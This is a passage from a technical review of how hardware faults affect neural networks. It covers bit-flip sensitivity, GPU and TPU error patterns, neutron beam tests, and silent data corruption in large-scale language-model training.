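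The way a chip encodes negative numbers also affects how much a flipped bit changes a value. Two's complement encodes 3 as 00000011, and flipping the top bit gives −125. In sign-magnitude encoding the top bit records only the sign, so the same flip gives −3. Since most weights are close to zero, the error is usually far smaller with sign-magnitude. *Quantifying the impact of data encoding on DNN fault tolerance* (Pyne, Pentecost and colleagues, 2020) compared the two encodings on the six types of network from *Ares*. With sign-magnitude, the networks tolerated up to ten times as many flipped bits without using more storage.

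### How often one wrong value changes the answer

A single random fault usually has around a one per cent chance, or lower, of changing the network's answer. In tests by Li and colleagues, 1.62 per cent of faults changed the top category chosen by a classifier called NiN when it used 32-bit floating-point numbers. The figure was 0.28 per cent with 16-bit numbers, which have only five exponent bits. For AlexNet, the rates were 0.38 per cent with 32-bit numbers and 0.32 per cent with 16-bit numbers. Li and colleagues' 2025 review lists later estimates of 0.1 to about 1 per cent for other classifiers, and figures of around 0.1 per cent for two driving networks. These studies used different number formats and injected faults at different points, so small differences between their results mean little.

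Li and colleagues call such networks "naturally highly resilient", but they write in the same article that their original work challenged the belief in built-in tolerance, because even a single transient fault can cause a safety violation. These statements are compatible because the share of faults that do harm can be small even if a single fault can do serious harm.

An average over the whole network can hide weak parts. Engineers at Meta therefore proposed a measure for individual parts, the parameter vulnerability factor (PVF). Jiao, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *PVF*, define it as the probability that corrupting a given parameter, or group of parameters, leads to a wrong output. They estimate it as

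PVF = D / N

where N is the number of runs with an injected fault and D is the number of runs in which a correct prediction became wrong.

Meta's researchers tested a recommendation model that predicts whether a user will click on an item. They made a million runs for each part of the model and measured its parameter vulnerability factor (PVF), the chance that a corrupted parameter makes the output wrong. With one flipped bit per run, the PVF was 0.4 per cent for the final layers. It was below 0.0001 per cent for most of the embedding tables, which store a list of numbers for each user or item attribute. A single prediction reads only a few entries in these tables, so it usually doesn't read the corrupted one. In the 32-bit numbers, the top exponent bit was the most vulnerable, and the sign bit mattered less. Meta used PVF to decide how to handle errors in its own AI chip, MTIA.

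A PVF of 0.4 per cent means that four in a thousand predictions will be wrong when a fault has already occurred in that part of the model. The overall risk also depends on how often faults occur there, and random faults hit larger parts more often. In LeNet, a small network that reads digits, Jiao and colleagues found the highest PVF in the first convolutional layer. But that layer has only 150 of the network's 44,190 weights, so a random flip lands in it about once in 300 times.

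According to the summary of the LeNet result in *ML Accelerator Reliability* (Deutsch, Ulitzsch and colleagues, 2025), more than 2.5 per cent of the bits in a convolutional layer change the answer when flipped. One bit of a 32-bit weight is 3.1 per cent of its bits, so the figure would fit a layer in which the top exponent bit of most weights is critical and almost all other bits are harmless.

Tests of permanent faults also point to the exponent bits. Ruospo, Pappalardo and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability of Deep Neural Networks*, revisit a 2019 study in which they forced single bits of 32-bit weights to stay at 0 or 1. They injected about 9,000 faults into almost every layer of a LeNet-type classifier and of Tiny YOLO, which detects objects in photographs. In the classifier, every unsafe fault was in an exponent bit. They counted a fault as unsafe if it changed the top category or shifted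 the confidence in it by more than 5 per cent.

### Object detectors

A detector can go wrong in more ways than a classifier because it has to locate and label several objects. For Tiny YOLO, Ruospo and colleagues counted a fault as unsafe if it changed the number of detected objects or their labels, or moved the main object by more than 5 per cent. In one example, the faulty network found only two of the four objects in a street scene.

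The result also depended on the image. In a crowded photograph of horses, faults in any layer caused more unsafe results than in the other images, and in one case the network detected a single sheep. Ruospo and colleagues conclude that complex scenes are more prone to such mistakes. They used only seven images, so this is weak evidence of how much the risk varies between scenes, but it fits the explanation that a network is less protected from faults when the margin between its possible answers is narrow.

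### Why no layer is always the weakest

Studies disagree about which layers are most sensitive, as the table shows.

| Study | Network | Type of fault | Most sensitive layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | AlexNet, CaffeNet | Transient | Later layers |
| Salami and colleagues | Digit reader | Transient | Later layers |
| Salami and colleagues | Digit reader | Permanent | Earlier layers |
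| Ruospo and colleagues | LeNet type | Permanent, in weights | Convolutional layers, which come first |
| Jiao and colleagues | LeNet | Flipped weight bit | First layer |
| Jiao and colleagues | Recommendation model | Flipped weight bit | Final layers |
| Bires and colleagues | ResNet8 | Flipped activation bit | First layers |

An error near the input passes through more layers, which could remove it or spread it. Which effect is stronger depends on the network and the fault. AlexNet and CaffeNet have normalisation layers that shrink large errors. NiN has none, and Li and colleagues found that its SDC rate was roughly the same in every layer. In the simulated circuit of Salami and colleagues, the early layers were the largest and took the longest to compute, so a permanent fault had more time to corrupt their results, while a transient fault lasted one clock cycle regardless of layer size.

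Layer size also complicates comparisons of error rates. Reagen and colleagues found that the tolerable share of flipped bits was up to 2,781 times higher in one layer than in another layer of the same network. But at the same rate, a layer with a million weights receives a thousand times as many flips as one with a thousand weights.

The same caution applies to whole networks. With 16-bit weights, the large image classifier VGG16 tolerated about 4 flipped bits per billion without losing accuracy, while a small digit-reading network tolerated about 6 per million, a rate 1,500 times as high. But VGG16 has about 135 million weights and the digit reader has 600,000, so the limits are roughly 9 and 58 flipped bits in total. Most of the difference in rate therefore comes from size.

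Networks with the same design and training data can still differ in how well they tolerate faults. Pyne and colleagues trained a classifier repeatedly, changing only the random starting point. With two's complement weights, the error rate that the copies could tolerate before their mistakes rose by 0.5 per cent varied by up to a factor of four. They warn that it could be dangerous, for example in a self-driving car, to assume that retraining leaves fault tolerance unchanged. Ruospo and colleagues likewise argue that any change to the weights may invalidate an earlier assessment.

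### The average flip and the worst one

The most damaging bit flip in a network can be far worse than the average one. In *Terminal Brain Damage* (2019), Hong, Frigo and colleagues examined 19 image classifiers with 32-bit floating-point weights. They called a weight vulnerable if flipping a single one of its bits could reduce accuracy by more than a tenth, for example from 90 per cent to below 81 per cent. In most of the networks, between 40 and 50 per cent of the weights were vulnerable, and in one network 99 per cent were. Most networks also had at least one weight in which a single flipped bit destroyed over 90 per cent of the accuracy.

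These shares do not mean that half of all flips are harmful, since a vulnerable weight may have only one dangerous bit out of 32. For VGG16, Hong and colleagues found that 42.1 per cent of weights were vulnerable at the top exponent bit. A random flip therefore has a chance of at least

42.1% / 32 ≈ 1.3%

of causing this much damage. In the same network, nearly 99 per cent of random flips may be harmless while almost every second weight contains a bit that can do serious harm.

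When Hong and colleagues doubled the width of the layers in a digit-recognition network, the share of vulnerable weights stayed at 50 per cent. Dropout and batch normalisation lowered the share by at most about six percentage points. The activation function had a much larger effect. The network in which 99 per cent of weights were vulnerable used a variant of ReLU that lets negative values through, so very large negative errors could spread as well as positive ones.

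Limiting the size of values made the greatest difference. Replacing AlexNet's ReLU with a version that caps outputs at 6 reduced the share of vulnerable weights from 47 to 3 per cent. In a network that reads digits, storing the weights with fewer bits reduced the share from 50 per cent to between 1 and 2 per cent. This agrees with El Mhamdi and Guerraoui's theoretical result that a network can tolerate arbitrary errors only if something limits their size.

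Later work on worst-case flips shows a similar gap between formats. *The Weight of a Bit* (2026) lists earlier findings that one particular flip can make a network with 32-bit floating-point weights lose more than 90 per cent of its accuracy. Networks with integer weights of four to eight bits were harder to break, but about 13 chosen flips were enough to bring their accuracy close to zero.

### Does accuracy decline gradually?

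The average accuracy of many damaged networks can decline smoothly even if each network fails suddenly. Suppose one bit flip in a hundred is disastrous and the rest do nothing. Each network works normally until its first disastrous flip and then breaks down. As the number of flips grows, more of the networks fail, so the average accuracy falls gradually.

Ko and colleagues found this pattern in ResNet-50, a common image classifier, running with bfloat16 numbers. They flipped random bits in its weights and activations and repeated the test 100 times at each error rate. At 1 flipped bit per 100 million, most runs remained reasonably accurate, but in some the accuracy fell towards zero.

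Hong and colleagues' results help to explain these numbers. They found that flipping the top exponent bit was dangerous in about 48 per cent of ResNet-50's weights. If the same share applies in bfloat16, a random flip in a 16-bit weight has about a 3 per cent chance (48% / 16) of being dangerous. The network's 25.6 million weights contain about 410 million bits. The table compares the resulting estimate, which ignores errors in the activations, with what Ko and colleagues observed.

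| Flipped bits | Expected flips in the weights | Estimated share of badly damaged networks | Observed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per billion | 0.4 | 1% | Essentially unchanged |
| 1 per 100 million | 4 | 12% | Mostly good, with some runs near zero |
| 1 per 10 million | 41 | 71% | Near zero in most runs |

The estimate is rough, but it shows that a few disastrous bit flips can explain the collapse without a slow build-up of small errors. In the same tests, language models failed at error rates 100 to 1,000 times lower.

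Fixed-point networks behave somewhat differently because no single flip can create an extremely large number. Reagen and colleagues found that as the error rate rose, accuracy at first stayed constant, then declined slowly and finally fell steeply. The slow decline covered a wider range of error rates in VGG16 than in ResNet-50. Averages were misleading here too. When the team flipped one bit in a thousand in a digit reader, it misread 12.2 per cent of the digits on average, but the median was only 6.8 per cent, because a few patterns of flips did much more damage than the rest.

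### Which versions of the claim hold

The claim that most random faults do no harm is well supported for classifiers when a fault corrupts only one value. In the tests that Li and colleagues collected, 98 to 99.9 per cent of faults left the top category unchanged. There is less evidence for detectors, and their results depend more on the image. The claim does not cover faults that corrupt many values, and a single fault in a chip can corrupt thousands.

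In a classifier with ordinary floating-point weights, one flipped exponent bit can destroy nearly all of the accuracy. Hong and colleagues found such bits in most of the networks they examined. Using integer weights and limiting activations greatly reduce the number of dangerous bits, but tests still found some. Finding none in one network is weak evidence that another has none, since even retraining can change the result.

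Accuracy declines gradually only under certain conditions. Fixed-point networks often lose accuracy slowly over a limited range of error rates before they collapse. In floating-point networks, the smooth decline in accuracy comes largely from averaging networks that still work with networks that have already failed. A car or a medical device runs one copy of a network, and a single bit flip may make that copy useless without warning.

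## How one fault in a chip corrupts many numbers

Most of the experiments described so far corrupt only one number. But in a real accelerator, thousands of arithmetic units share the same schedulers, memories and data paths, so one particle strike on a shared part can produce dozens or even thousands of wrong numbers.

### Shared parts of a GPU

A program on a GPU runs as thousands of threads, which follow the same instructions but work on different data. NVIDIA's GPUs group threads into warps of 32 that execute each instruction together. Each warp runs on one of the chip's streaming multiprocessors (SMs). Each SM has its own arithmetic units, registers, fast memory and warp schedulers, and another scheduler distributes work among the SMs.

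The more threads depend on a part, the more numbers a fault in it can corrupt.

| Faulty part | Threads that depend on it | Typical damage |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic unit or register | One | One wrong value |
| Warp scheduler | At least one warp | 32 or more wrong values |
| Fast memory of an SM | Those on the SM that read the faulty data | A line or block of wrong values |
| Chip-wide scheduler or cache | Potentially all | Up to the whole output |

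A warp scheduler tracks which warps are ready and which instruction each executes next. If a fault changes this record, all 32 threads in a warp may skip an instruction or execute it before their data arrives. The arithmetic units then calculate correctly but with the wrong numbers, an error that ECC cannot detect. *Characterizing a Neutron-Induced Fault Model for Deep Neural Networks* (Fernandes dos Santos, Kritikakou and colleagues, 2022) cites circuit-level simulations in which a single fault in a shared unit could change the output of every thread in a warp.

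### Lines and blocks of wrong values

The shape of the damage follows from how matrix multiplication works. When a chip multiplies the matrices A and B, the entry in row i and column j of the result is

c_ij = a_i1 b_1j + a_i2 b_2j + … + a_in b_nj

Every entry in row i of the result depends on a_i2. If a_i2 is wrong by e, the entry in column j is wrong by e × b_2j, so the fault causes errors across the row. A wrong number in B causes errors down a column in the same way. A fault that corrupts only the running total for one entry affects only that entry.

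Blocks of errors arise because a GPU multiplying matrices A and B divides the result into rectangular tiles and assigns each tile to a group of threads on one SM. These threads copy a strip of A and a strip of B into fast memory and wait until all of them have finished copying. They then multiply the strips and move on to the next pair. If a fault lets some threads skip the wait, they may multiply numbers left over from the previous strips. A fault that sends threads to the wrong SM can also corrupt the whole tile.

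Chips often compute a convolution as a matrix product whose rows correspond to positions in the image and whose columns correspond to filters. An error across a row therefore corrupts every filter's result at one position, while an error across a block corrupts the results of many filters at many positions. Later layers combine an isolated wrong number with mostly correct ones, but in a block the neighbouring numbers are wrong too. Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues consider block errors potentially the most severe kind for neural networks.

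### Systolic arrays

Google's TPU multiplies matrices in a systolic array, a grid of connected multiply-and-add units. In a common design, each unit holds one weight, while activations move from left to right and partial sums move from top to bottom. When a layer is too large to process in one pass, accumulators below the grid add up the partial sums.

In this design, a flipped bit in a partial sum corrupts one output. A flipped bit in an activation affects only the columns that the activation has not yet crossed. A wrong weight does the most damage because it corrupts every result from its column until the array loads new weights.

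Rech (2022), in *Can we Rely on Self-Driving Cars*, compares the errors that neutrons caused in convolutions on the two kinds of chip.

| Shape of the error | GPU | TPU |
|---|---|---|
| Single value | 43% | 64% |
| Line | 12% | 6% |
| Block | 45% | 11% |
| Scattered values | – | 19% |

The errors on the TPU were also small. In 91 per cent of cases, the wrong value was off by one, for example 79 or 81 instead of 80. Errors on the GPU ranged from tiny to enormous. The TPU's 8-bit integers probably explain part of this difference, since they cannot represent enormous values. The comparison therefore does not isolate the effect of the grid.

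In *Analysis of Single Event Induced Bit Faults in a Deep Neural Network*, Jonckers, Vinck and colleagues (2025) simulated an 8-bit systolic-array accelerator register by register. They flipped one random bit at a random moment and checked whether this changed a small image classifier's prediction. Faults in the array's 8-bit registers rarely did. The accumulators, which hold 32-bit sums, were the most vulnerable part.

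| Network and task | Accuracy without faults | Highest chance that a fault in an accumulator changes the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Three fully connected layers, handwritten digits | 96.9% | about 25% |
| LeNet, handwritten digits | 98.6% | about 2.5% |
| LeNet, colour photographs | 70.8% | about 30% |

Faults in the wide registers are dangerous even though the chip later converts each sum to eight bits. Suppose, for example, that the chip divides the sum by 256, rounds it and clips it to the range from −128 to 127, so that a sum of 12,800 becomes 50. Flipping one of the sum's lowest eight bits changes this result by at most one, but flipping any of the top 17 bits changes it to 127 or −128. Accumulators also hold their sums for longer than other registers hold their values, so a fault has more time to corrupt them.

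These percentages apply only after a fault has hit an accumulator, and they come from small networks, but they still show how much the result depends on both the chip and the network. The same hardware was about ten times safer with LeNet than with the simpler digit reader. LeNet lost this advantage on colour photographs, probably because it classified them with less confidence.

### How a beam test works

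Simulations can inject faults only where the simulated design allows it, while a beam test exposes the actual chip to radiation, including schedulers and other parts that software cannot reach. Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues used neutron beams at ChipIR in the United Kingdom and LANSCE in the United States. Both beams have a range of neutron energies similar to that of neutrons in the atmosphere.

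A test has five steps:

1. The researchers run the network without the beam and record the correct outputs.
2. They run it repeatedly in the beam and compare each output with the recorded one.
3. They count the SDCs and DUEs. Monitoring programs restart the software or the whole computer when it stops responding.
4. They calculate the fluence, the total number of neutrons per square centimetre. It equals the flux (neutrons per square centimetre per second) multiplied by the exposure time.
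5. They convert the error count into a FIT rate for natural conditions.

The conversion begins with the cross-section σ, which Fernandes dos Santos, Carro and Rech, in *Understanding and Improving GPUs' Reliability Combining Beam Experiments with Fault Simulation*, define as

σ = number of errors / fluence

It has the unit of an area and describes how large a target the chip presents, counting only hits that cause an output error. About 13 neutrons pass through each square centimetre per hour at sea level, so

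FIT = σ × 13 × 10⁹

The beam delivered about 3.5 million neutrons per square centimetre per second, which gives a fluence of about 3 × 10¹¹ neutrons per square centimetre over 24 hours. If the researchers count 100 SDCs in that time, the cross-section is 3.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ square centimetres. At sea level, the rate would be about 4.3 FIT, or one SDC per chip about every 26,500 years.

Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues describe the beam as about eight orders of magnitude stronger than the natural flux, but their figures give a factor of about 970 million. That is close to ChipIR's upper limit, which *Improving AI reliability for space and safety-critical applications* (Oliver, 2024) gives as a billion. The team reports a total exposure equal to more than 380,000 years of natural operation, which is a very low estimate. At the stated flux, a single 24-hour test corresponds to over two million years,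 and they tested every network for at least 24 hours.

The scaling is valid only if two strikes rarely affect the same run, as they almost never would in nature. The researchers therefore kept the error rate below one per thousand runs. Running a program for longer does not change its FIT rate, because errors and neutrons increase together. Using more of the chip at once raises the rate, because more active circuits are exposed.

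Beam tests also have limits. Researchers see a wrong output but not the transistor where the error began. A neutron beam mainly reproduces transient faults and reveals little about ageing or manufacturing defects. Rare outcomes are hard to measure precisely. If 8 of 100 SDCs are critical, chance could easily have produced 4 or 15 instead. Nvidia, which uses beam data to decide how much ECC a design needs, reports that when a complete computer is in the beam, too much flux makes other components fail. Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues publish only relative rates to protect business secrets, so a carmaker cannot use their results to estimate how many failures to expect.

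### Neutrons and object detectors

Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues tested two NVIDIA GPUs, the older Tesla K40 (Kepler design) and the newer Tesla V100 (Volta design). The K40 ran two object detectors, YOLOv1 and Faster R-CNN, and the classifier ResNet. The V100 ran the detector YOLOv3 with 16-bit and 32-bit numbers. They aimed the beam at the processor and excluded main memory from the evaluation. On the V100, the main memory was too close to the processor for the beam to avoid it, so they tested that GPU only with error correction (ECC) switched on.

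Detected unrecoverable errors (DUEs) were more common than silent data corruptions in every configuration. Error-correcting code (ECC) made DUEs up to 30 per cent more frequent on the K40, because ECC stops the program when it finds a double bit flip.

The table shows what share of the SDCs were critical. The ResNet figures come from Rech.

| Network | GPU | Critical share without ECC | Critical share with ECC |
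|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv1 | K40 | 8% | 61% |
| Faster R-CNN | K40 | 5% | 25% |
| ResNet | K40 | 8% | 16% |
| YOLOv3, 16-bit | V100 | not tested | 21% |
| YOLOv3, 32-bit | V100 | not tested | 27% |

These percentages are shares of SDCs and exclude masked faults and DUEs, so the 61 per cent for YOLOv1 does not mean that most neutron strikes make it miss an object.

A network with a higher share of critical SDCs also does not necessarily have a higher rate of them. Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues found that Faster R-CNN and ResNet had more than ten times as many SDCs as YOLO, which they attribute to more complex software. If that gap also holds with ECC on, Faster R-CNN has about four times as many critical errors as YOLOv1 despite its lower share. The researchers suggest that YOLOv1 has the highest share because it is the simplest network. However, YOLOv3 ran on a different GPU from YOLOv1,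 so the difference between the two versions may come partly from the hardware.

### Why ECC removes mostly harmless errors

Error-correcting code (ECC) protects the GPU's registers, caches and shared memory. Faults there usually corrupt a single number or a line of numbers, which a network often tolerates. ECC does not protect the schedulers or the arithmetic units, whose faults cause most of the blocks of corrupted numbers. Turning on ECC therefore removes many harmless errors but leaves most of the dangerous ones.

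ECC can sharply raise the critical share of SDCs without making the chip more dangerous, if it removes mostly tolerable errors. Suppose that 92 of 100 SDCs are tolerable and 8 are critical. If ECC removes 87 of the tolerable errors and none of the critical ones, 13 SDCs remain. The critical share rises from 8 to 62 per cent, although there are still 8 critical errors.

How much ECC reduced the total number of SDCs in the beam test is less clear, because two versions of the paper disagree. According to the main paper, the SDC rates of YOLOv1, Faster R-CNN and ResNet were 21, 13.6 and 22 per cent lower with ECC. An earlier version, *Characterizing Deep Neural Networks Neutrons-Induced Error Model* (Fernandes dos Santos, Kritikakou and colleagues, 2022), gives these figures as the percentages of SDCs that remained with ECC.

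The earlier wording is much more plausible. If ECC had lowered YOLOv1's SDC rate by 21 per cent, 79 of every 100 SDCs would remain, and 48 of them would be critical, up from 8 without ECC. There is no obvious way for ECC to create six times as many critical errors. The earlier wording also fits better with Rech's statement that switching ECC off increases SDCs about tenfold. If the earlier wording is right, the published percentages give these rough estimates.

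| Network | Critical errors per 100 SDCs without ECC | SDCs that remain with ECC | Critical errors among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv1 | 8 | 21 | about 13 |
| Faster R-CNN | 5 | 14 | about 3 |
| ResNet | 8 | 22 | about 4 |

The apparent increase for YOLOv1 may be due to chance, since critical errors are a small part of the total. The estimates suggest that ECC removes around four fifths of all SDCs but at best about half of the critical ones. A manufacturer that reports only the overall reduction in SDCs would make ECC look much more effective for safety than it is.

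### Newer chips and networks

The K40 and V100 date from 2013 and 2017, and none of the networks in these tests was a transformer, the design behind today's language models. More recent beam tests have begun to include vision transformers, which apply the same design to images. *Cross-Layer Reliability Evaluation and Efficient Hardening of Large Vision Transformers Models* covers 12 of them on two NVIDIA GPU designs, with more than 70 hours of beam time and 600 hours of software fault simulation. It combines the two methods because detailed simulation of such large models can take years.

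*Vision Transformer Reliability Evaluation on the Coral Edge TPU* (Coelho, Bodmann and colleagues, 2025) tested vision transformers on Google's small, low-power TPU. ISIS's *Testing the robustness of new AI technology for image processing* calls this the first study of how atmospheric neutrons affect transformers on TPUs. ISIS also equates the exposure with more than 258 billion years of natural radiation, which cannot be right, because even a beam a billion times stronger than natural radiation would take more than 258 years to deliver it. The intended unit may have been hours.

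Beam tests usually reveal only the output. *Shooting Neutrons at Neurons* (2026) describes a test at ChipIR of a spiking neural network, whose neurons communicate in brief pulses, running on a reprogrammable chip. The set-up can read out the network's full internal state during the test, so it can show more of an error's path. Commercial GPUs do not offer comparable access.

### How realistic is a single flipped bit?

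Neutron beam time is scarce, so most researchers inject faults in software instead. According to Ruospo and colleagues, flipping individual parameter bits is among the most studied fault models of the past decade. Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues examined whether single bit flips cause the same kind of damage as neutrons.

They modified NVIDIA's fault injector NVBitFI, which changes the results of instructions while a program runs on a real GPU. They compared four kinds of error:

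- one flipped bit in one thread's result;
- a random value in place of one thread's result;
- random values in place of the results of all 32 threads in a warp;
- zeros in place of the results of all 32 threads in a warp.

The errors that affect whole warps came from earlier low-level simulations of a GPU. Simulating everything at that level would have been impractical, because one configuration of a simple matrix multiplication would take about 480,000 hours (55 years) of computing time.

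In matrix multiplication, a flipped bit always produced one wrong element. With ordinary instructions, errors in a whole warp produced blocks of wrong elements in 99 per cent of cases for 16-bit numbers and 95 per cent for 32-bit numbers. With the V100's tensor cores, which are circuits for matrix multiplication, these shares fell to 95 and 69 per cent, perhaps because tensor cores round differently.

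The researchers then injected 2,000 errors of each kind into YOLOv3 for each number format. A flipped bit changed the network's output in any way in only 9.3 per cent of cases with 16-bit numbers and 2.9 per cent with 32-bit numbers. Combining all four kinds of error produced 3.53 times as many critical errors as flipped bits alone with 16-bit numbers, and 8.66 times as many with 32-bit numbers. The share of critical errors from this mix was close to that in the beam test, while the share from flipped bits alone was much lower.

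The number of wrong values explains only part of the difference. With 32-bit numbers, random values in all 32 threads of a warp caused critical errors in 50.1 per cent of cases, and a random value in a single thread caused them in 39.0 per cent. Zeros in a whole warp changed the output in only 4.0 per cent of cases. One random value can do far more harm than 32 zeros because about half of all random 32-bit patterns represent numbers with a magnitude of at least 2, and many of these are extremely large.

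The researchers used only images for which neutrons had already caused critical errors, so the rates may be too high for ordinary images. But they tested all four kinds of error on the same images, so the comparison between kinds is more reliable than the rates themselves. The mix gave each kind equal weight, although no one had measured how often each occurs in the chip. Its agreement with the beam test is encouraging, but a different mix might have matched just as well.

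The results weaken many reassuring estimates from software tests. If the ratios for YOLOv3 also applied to the classifiers that Li and colleagues tested, a critical rate of 1 per cent would become roughly 4 to 9 per cent. The ratios come from one detector on one GPU, so they are not suitable as general correction factors, but they show that tests that flip only one bit can seriously underestimate the danger from faults in a GPU's logic. For weights in a memory without ECC, a single flipped bit remains a realistic fault model.

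### Defects inside a data-centre GPU

Tung, Huang and colleagues (2026), from NVIDIA and two universities, studied permanent defects in more detail in *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*. They simulated a commercial data-centre GPU down to its individual logic gates, with the design reduced to two streaming multiprocessors (SMs), and forced one connection at a time to stay at 0 or 1. The simulated chip then ran 63 small test programs, such as additions and matrix products. The runs took over three million simulator hours in total. About 25,000 ended in silent data corruption (SDC) and 28,000 in a crash, hang or error report.

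Faults in the control logic often corrupted between 20 and 75 per cent of a streaming multiprocessor's output. Faults in the arithmetic units corrupted fewer values each, but these units take up most of the chip's area, so they have more faults.

The corrupted values also differed from those in typical software tests. Of the 600 million wrong values that Tung and colleagues collected, 50.68 per cent were zeros and 48.31 per cent were ordinary-looking numbers with flipped bits. Only 1.01 per cent were infinities or "not a number", the special codes that software can easily recognise as errors. Fewer than 40 per cent of the values with flipped bits had just one flipped bit, compared with 72 to 98 per cent in earlier studies of ordinary processors (CPUs).

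The errors also formed regular patterns. For example, tensor-core faults often produced errors that repeated every 16 memory addresses. This is probably because a GPU sends many numbers through the same circuit in a fixed order, so a defect in one path affects every sixteenth result.

Some of these findings suggest that a fault may damage a network less than the number of wrong values implies. In the tests on YOLOv3, zeros did much less harm than random values. Tung and colleagues found that flips were least common in the exponent bits, where they cause the largest errors. Simulating faults with random values may therefore overstate the effect of many defects, just as simulating them with single flips understates it.

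However, the zeros may be partly a result of the test method. Tung and colleagues filled the output memory with zeros before each run, so a skipped calculation left a zero. In a program that reuses memory, it might leave an old number instead, which could be more harmful.

Tung and colleagues propose using their statistics to make software-injected errors more realistic. A tester would divide a layer's output into groups that match the repeating patterns, then insert zeros, flipped bits or special codes at the frequencies measured for the faulty part. None of their test programs contained a neural network, so the study describes the errors that a defective GPU produces but not how often they change a model's answer.

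## Faulty chips in data centres and their effect on training

A processor can pass its factory tests, run for months without an error message and still get certain calculations wrong. Operators of large data centres began to describe such chips publicly in 2021. These faults matter especially in training language models, because thousands of GPUs compute together for weeks and each step builds on the results of the last.

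### Processors that give wrong answers

In *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (2021), Dixit and colleagues at Meta traced missing files to a single core of one processor. The core calculated 1.1 to the power of 53 as 0 instead of 156, although it got similar calculations right. In *Cores that Don't Count* (2021), Hochschild and colleagues at Google reported a few such cores per several thousand machines. Alibaba later examined more than a million processors and found that 3.61 in 10,000 caused silent data corruption (SDC).

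The often-quoted figure of one in a thousand comes from Meta. ZenML's *LLMOps database* gives it as about one fault per thousand devices, compared with one per million for soft errors from cosmic rays. The figures from Meta, Google and Alibaba agree only roughly, and they measure different things. Google counted cores per machine, while Alibaba counted whole processors. A share of defective devices also can't be converted into a failure rate such as FIT, because one defective processor may give a wrong answer every second and another only once a month.

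### Interruptions in large training runs

Most hardware failures in training are not silent. Meta published a record of 54 days of training Llama 3 405B on 16,384 GPUs. Lockwood's summary lists 466 interruptions, 47 of them planned. Of the 419 unplanned ones, faulty GPUs caused 148, GPU memory 72, software bugs 54, and network switches and cables 35. According to Tyagi and colleagues, Meta attributed only six of the 419 (1.4 per cent) to silent data corruption (SDC).

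Later papers often misquote this record. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) and *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) both give one hardware failure every 2.78 hours. But 2.78 hours is 54 days divided by all 466 interruptions, including those caused by software bugs and planned maintenance. Meta attributes over 66 per cent of the interruptions to hardware, and *Sparing Strategies to Minimize Reliability Impact on Large Training Jobs* (Quirk, Lennie and Ardestani, 2026) attributes over 70 per cent. Either share implies a hardware failure every four to five hours.

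Meta's six interruptions from silent data corruption (SDC) in 54 days average one every nine days. Google's estimate for training its Gemini models is similar, at one SDC event every week or two, though Meta's figure counts only the errors that stopped the run.

### Searching for silent errors

*Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that ByteDance used to look for silent errors while its models were training. Training often computes the same result twice to save memory, so the system compares the two results. It also checks a sample of the matrix multiplications. When something looks wrong, it confirms the error by comparing results bit by bit.

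In 35 million GPU-hours, the system found 18 SDC incidents on 13 faulty GPUs. Only three led to a visible failure, such as a loss that was "not a number" (NaN). The other 15 would probably have gone unnoticed.

| Training | GPU-hours | SDC incidents | GPU-hours per incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 405B | 21 million | 6 that interrupted the run | 3.5 million |
| ByteDance, visible failures only | 35 million | 3 | 12 million |
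| ByteDance, all incidents found | 35 million | 18 | 1.9 million |

On 10,000 GPUs, the ByteDance rate amounts to one incident every eight days. Visible failures were about three times as frequent in the Llama 3 run as at ByteDance, so it doesn't follow that Meta also had five silent errors for every visible one. The two companies' hardware and screening may have differed.

Eighteen incidents in 35 million GPU-hours is about 500 FIT per GPU. Lei and colleagues could reproduce every incident on the same GPU, so they attribute them all to lasting defects rather than the particle strikes that neutron-beam tests measure. Removing the bad chips helped, with 13 incidents in the first half of the period and five in the second.

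### How defective GPUs behave

Many of these defects develop while the chips are in use. In Zheng and colleagues' records, also from ByteDance, a quarter of the confirmed cases appeared in tests before deployment and another quarter in the first two months. Another 10 per cent appeared within six months, and 40 per cent after about a year. Once a GPU began making errors, it usually made more over time. The manufacturer's analysis suggests that heavy use gradually changes the electrical resistance in the arithmetic circuits.

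Defective GPUs vary in how often they give wrong results. Zheng and colleagues repeatedly replayed the workload that had exposed each defective GPU. Some GPUs gave a wrong result every time, others only once in 100 million replays. Errors also depended on the input values. Lei and colleagues traced one fault to a matrix multiplication that went wrong only when its inputs lay in certain ranges. When they trained a small language model on the same GPU 50 times, only one run deviated.

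The defects were often outside the circuits that training uses most. Matrix multiplication accounts for nearly all the arithmetic in a language model, but it was the first operation to show an error in only 17 per cent of the 23 GPUs that Zheng and colleagues studied. In four GPUs that failed at matrix multiplication, the errors affected 32-bit or 64-bit arithmetic in the general-purpose cores and sometimes other formats in the tensor cores. The 16-bit formats common in training worked correctly in all four.

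The two ByteDance papers disagree on whether memory is a source of errors. Zheng and colleagues rule it out because error-correcting code (ECC) protects it. Lei and colleagues found a stored number in which one bit had flipped without triggering the ECC, which suggests that this protection can fail.

### Why silent errors are undercounted

Records of interruptions leave out every error that does not stop the run. Even when an SDC does stop it, engineers may record the cause as a software bug. Zheng and colleagues describe one case in which a GPU miscounted how many pieces of text it had to send to each part of a model. The program crashed later because two arrays had different sizes, and the error message pointed to correct code. Engineers can spend days or weeks looking for a software bug in such cases before they suspect the hardware.

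The training loss is an unreliable sign of a faulty chip because it also fluctuates when the hardware is sound. Zheng and colleagues changed a tenth of the values in a model's arrays by 1 or 10 per cent during training. At first the loss differed from that of an unaltered run by less than 5 per cent, and the difference became harder to see as training went on. In a real incident, engineers restarted training ten times from the same saved copy of the model. The loss spiked in six of the runs, at different steps, and this irregularity made them suspect a GPU.

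Automatic checks miss many errors too. Training software usually checks for NaN and infinite values, but these made up only about 1 per cent of the wrong values in gate-level simulations by Tung and colleagues. Temperatures, clock speeds and hardware error counters looked normal on the defective GPUs at ByteDance, and standard stress tests missed more than 60 per cent of these GPUs. Lei and colleagues ran the manufacturer's diagnostics on eight machines with known faults and detected only two. These were hard cases, because the machines had already passed one round of screening. One GPU passed every test after a reboot and failed again a month later.

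Their monitoring system checks only some operations and samples others to limit overhead. They know of one faulty GPU that it missed, so the 18 incidents are a minimum.

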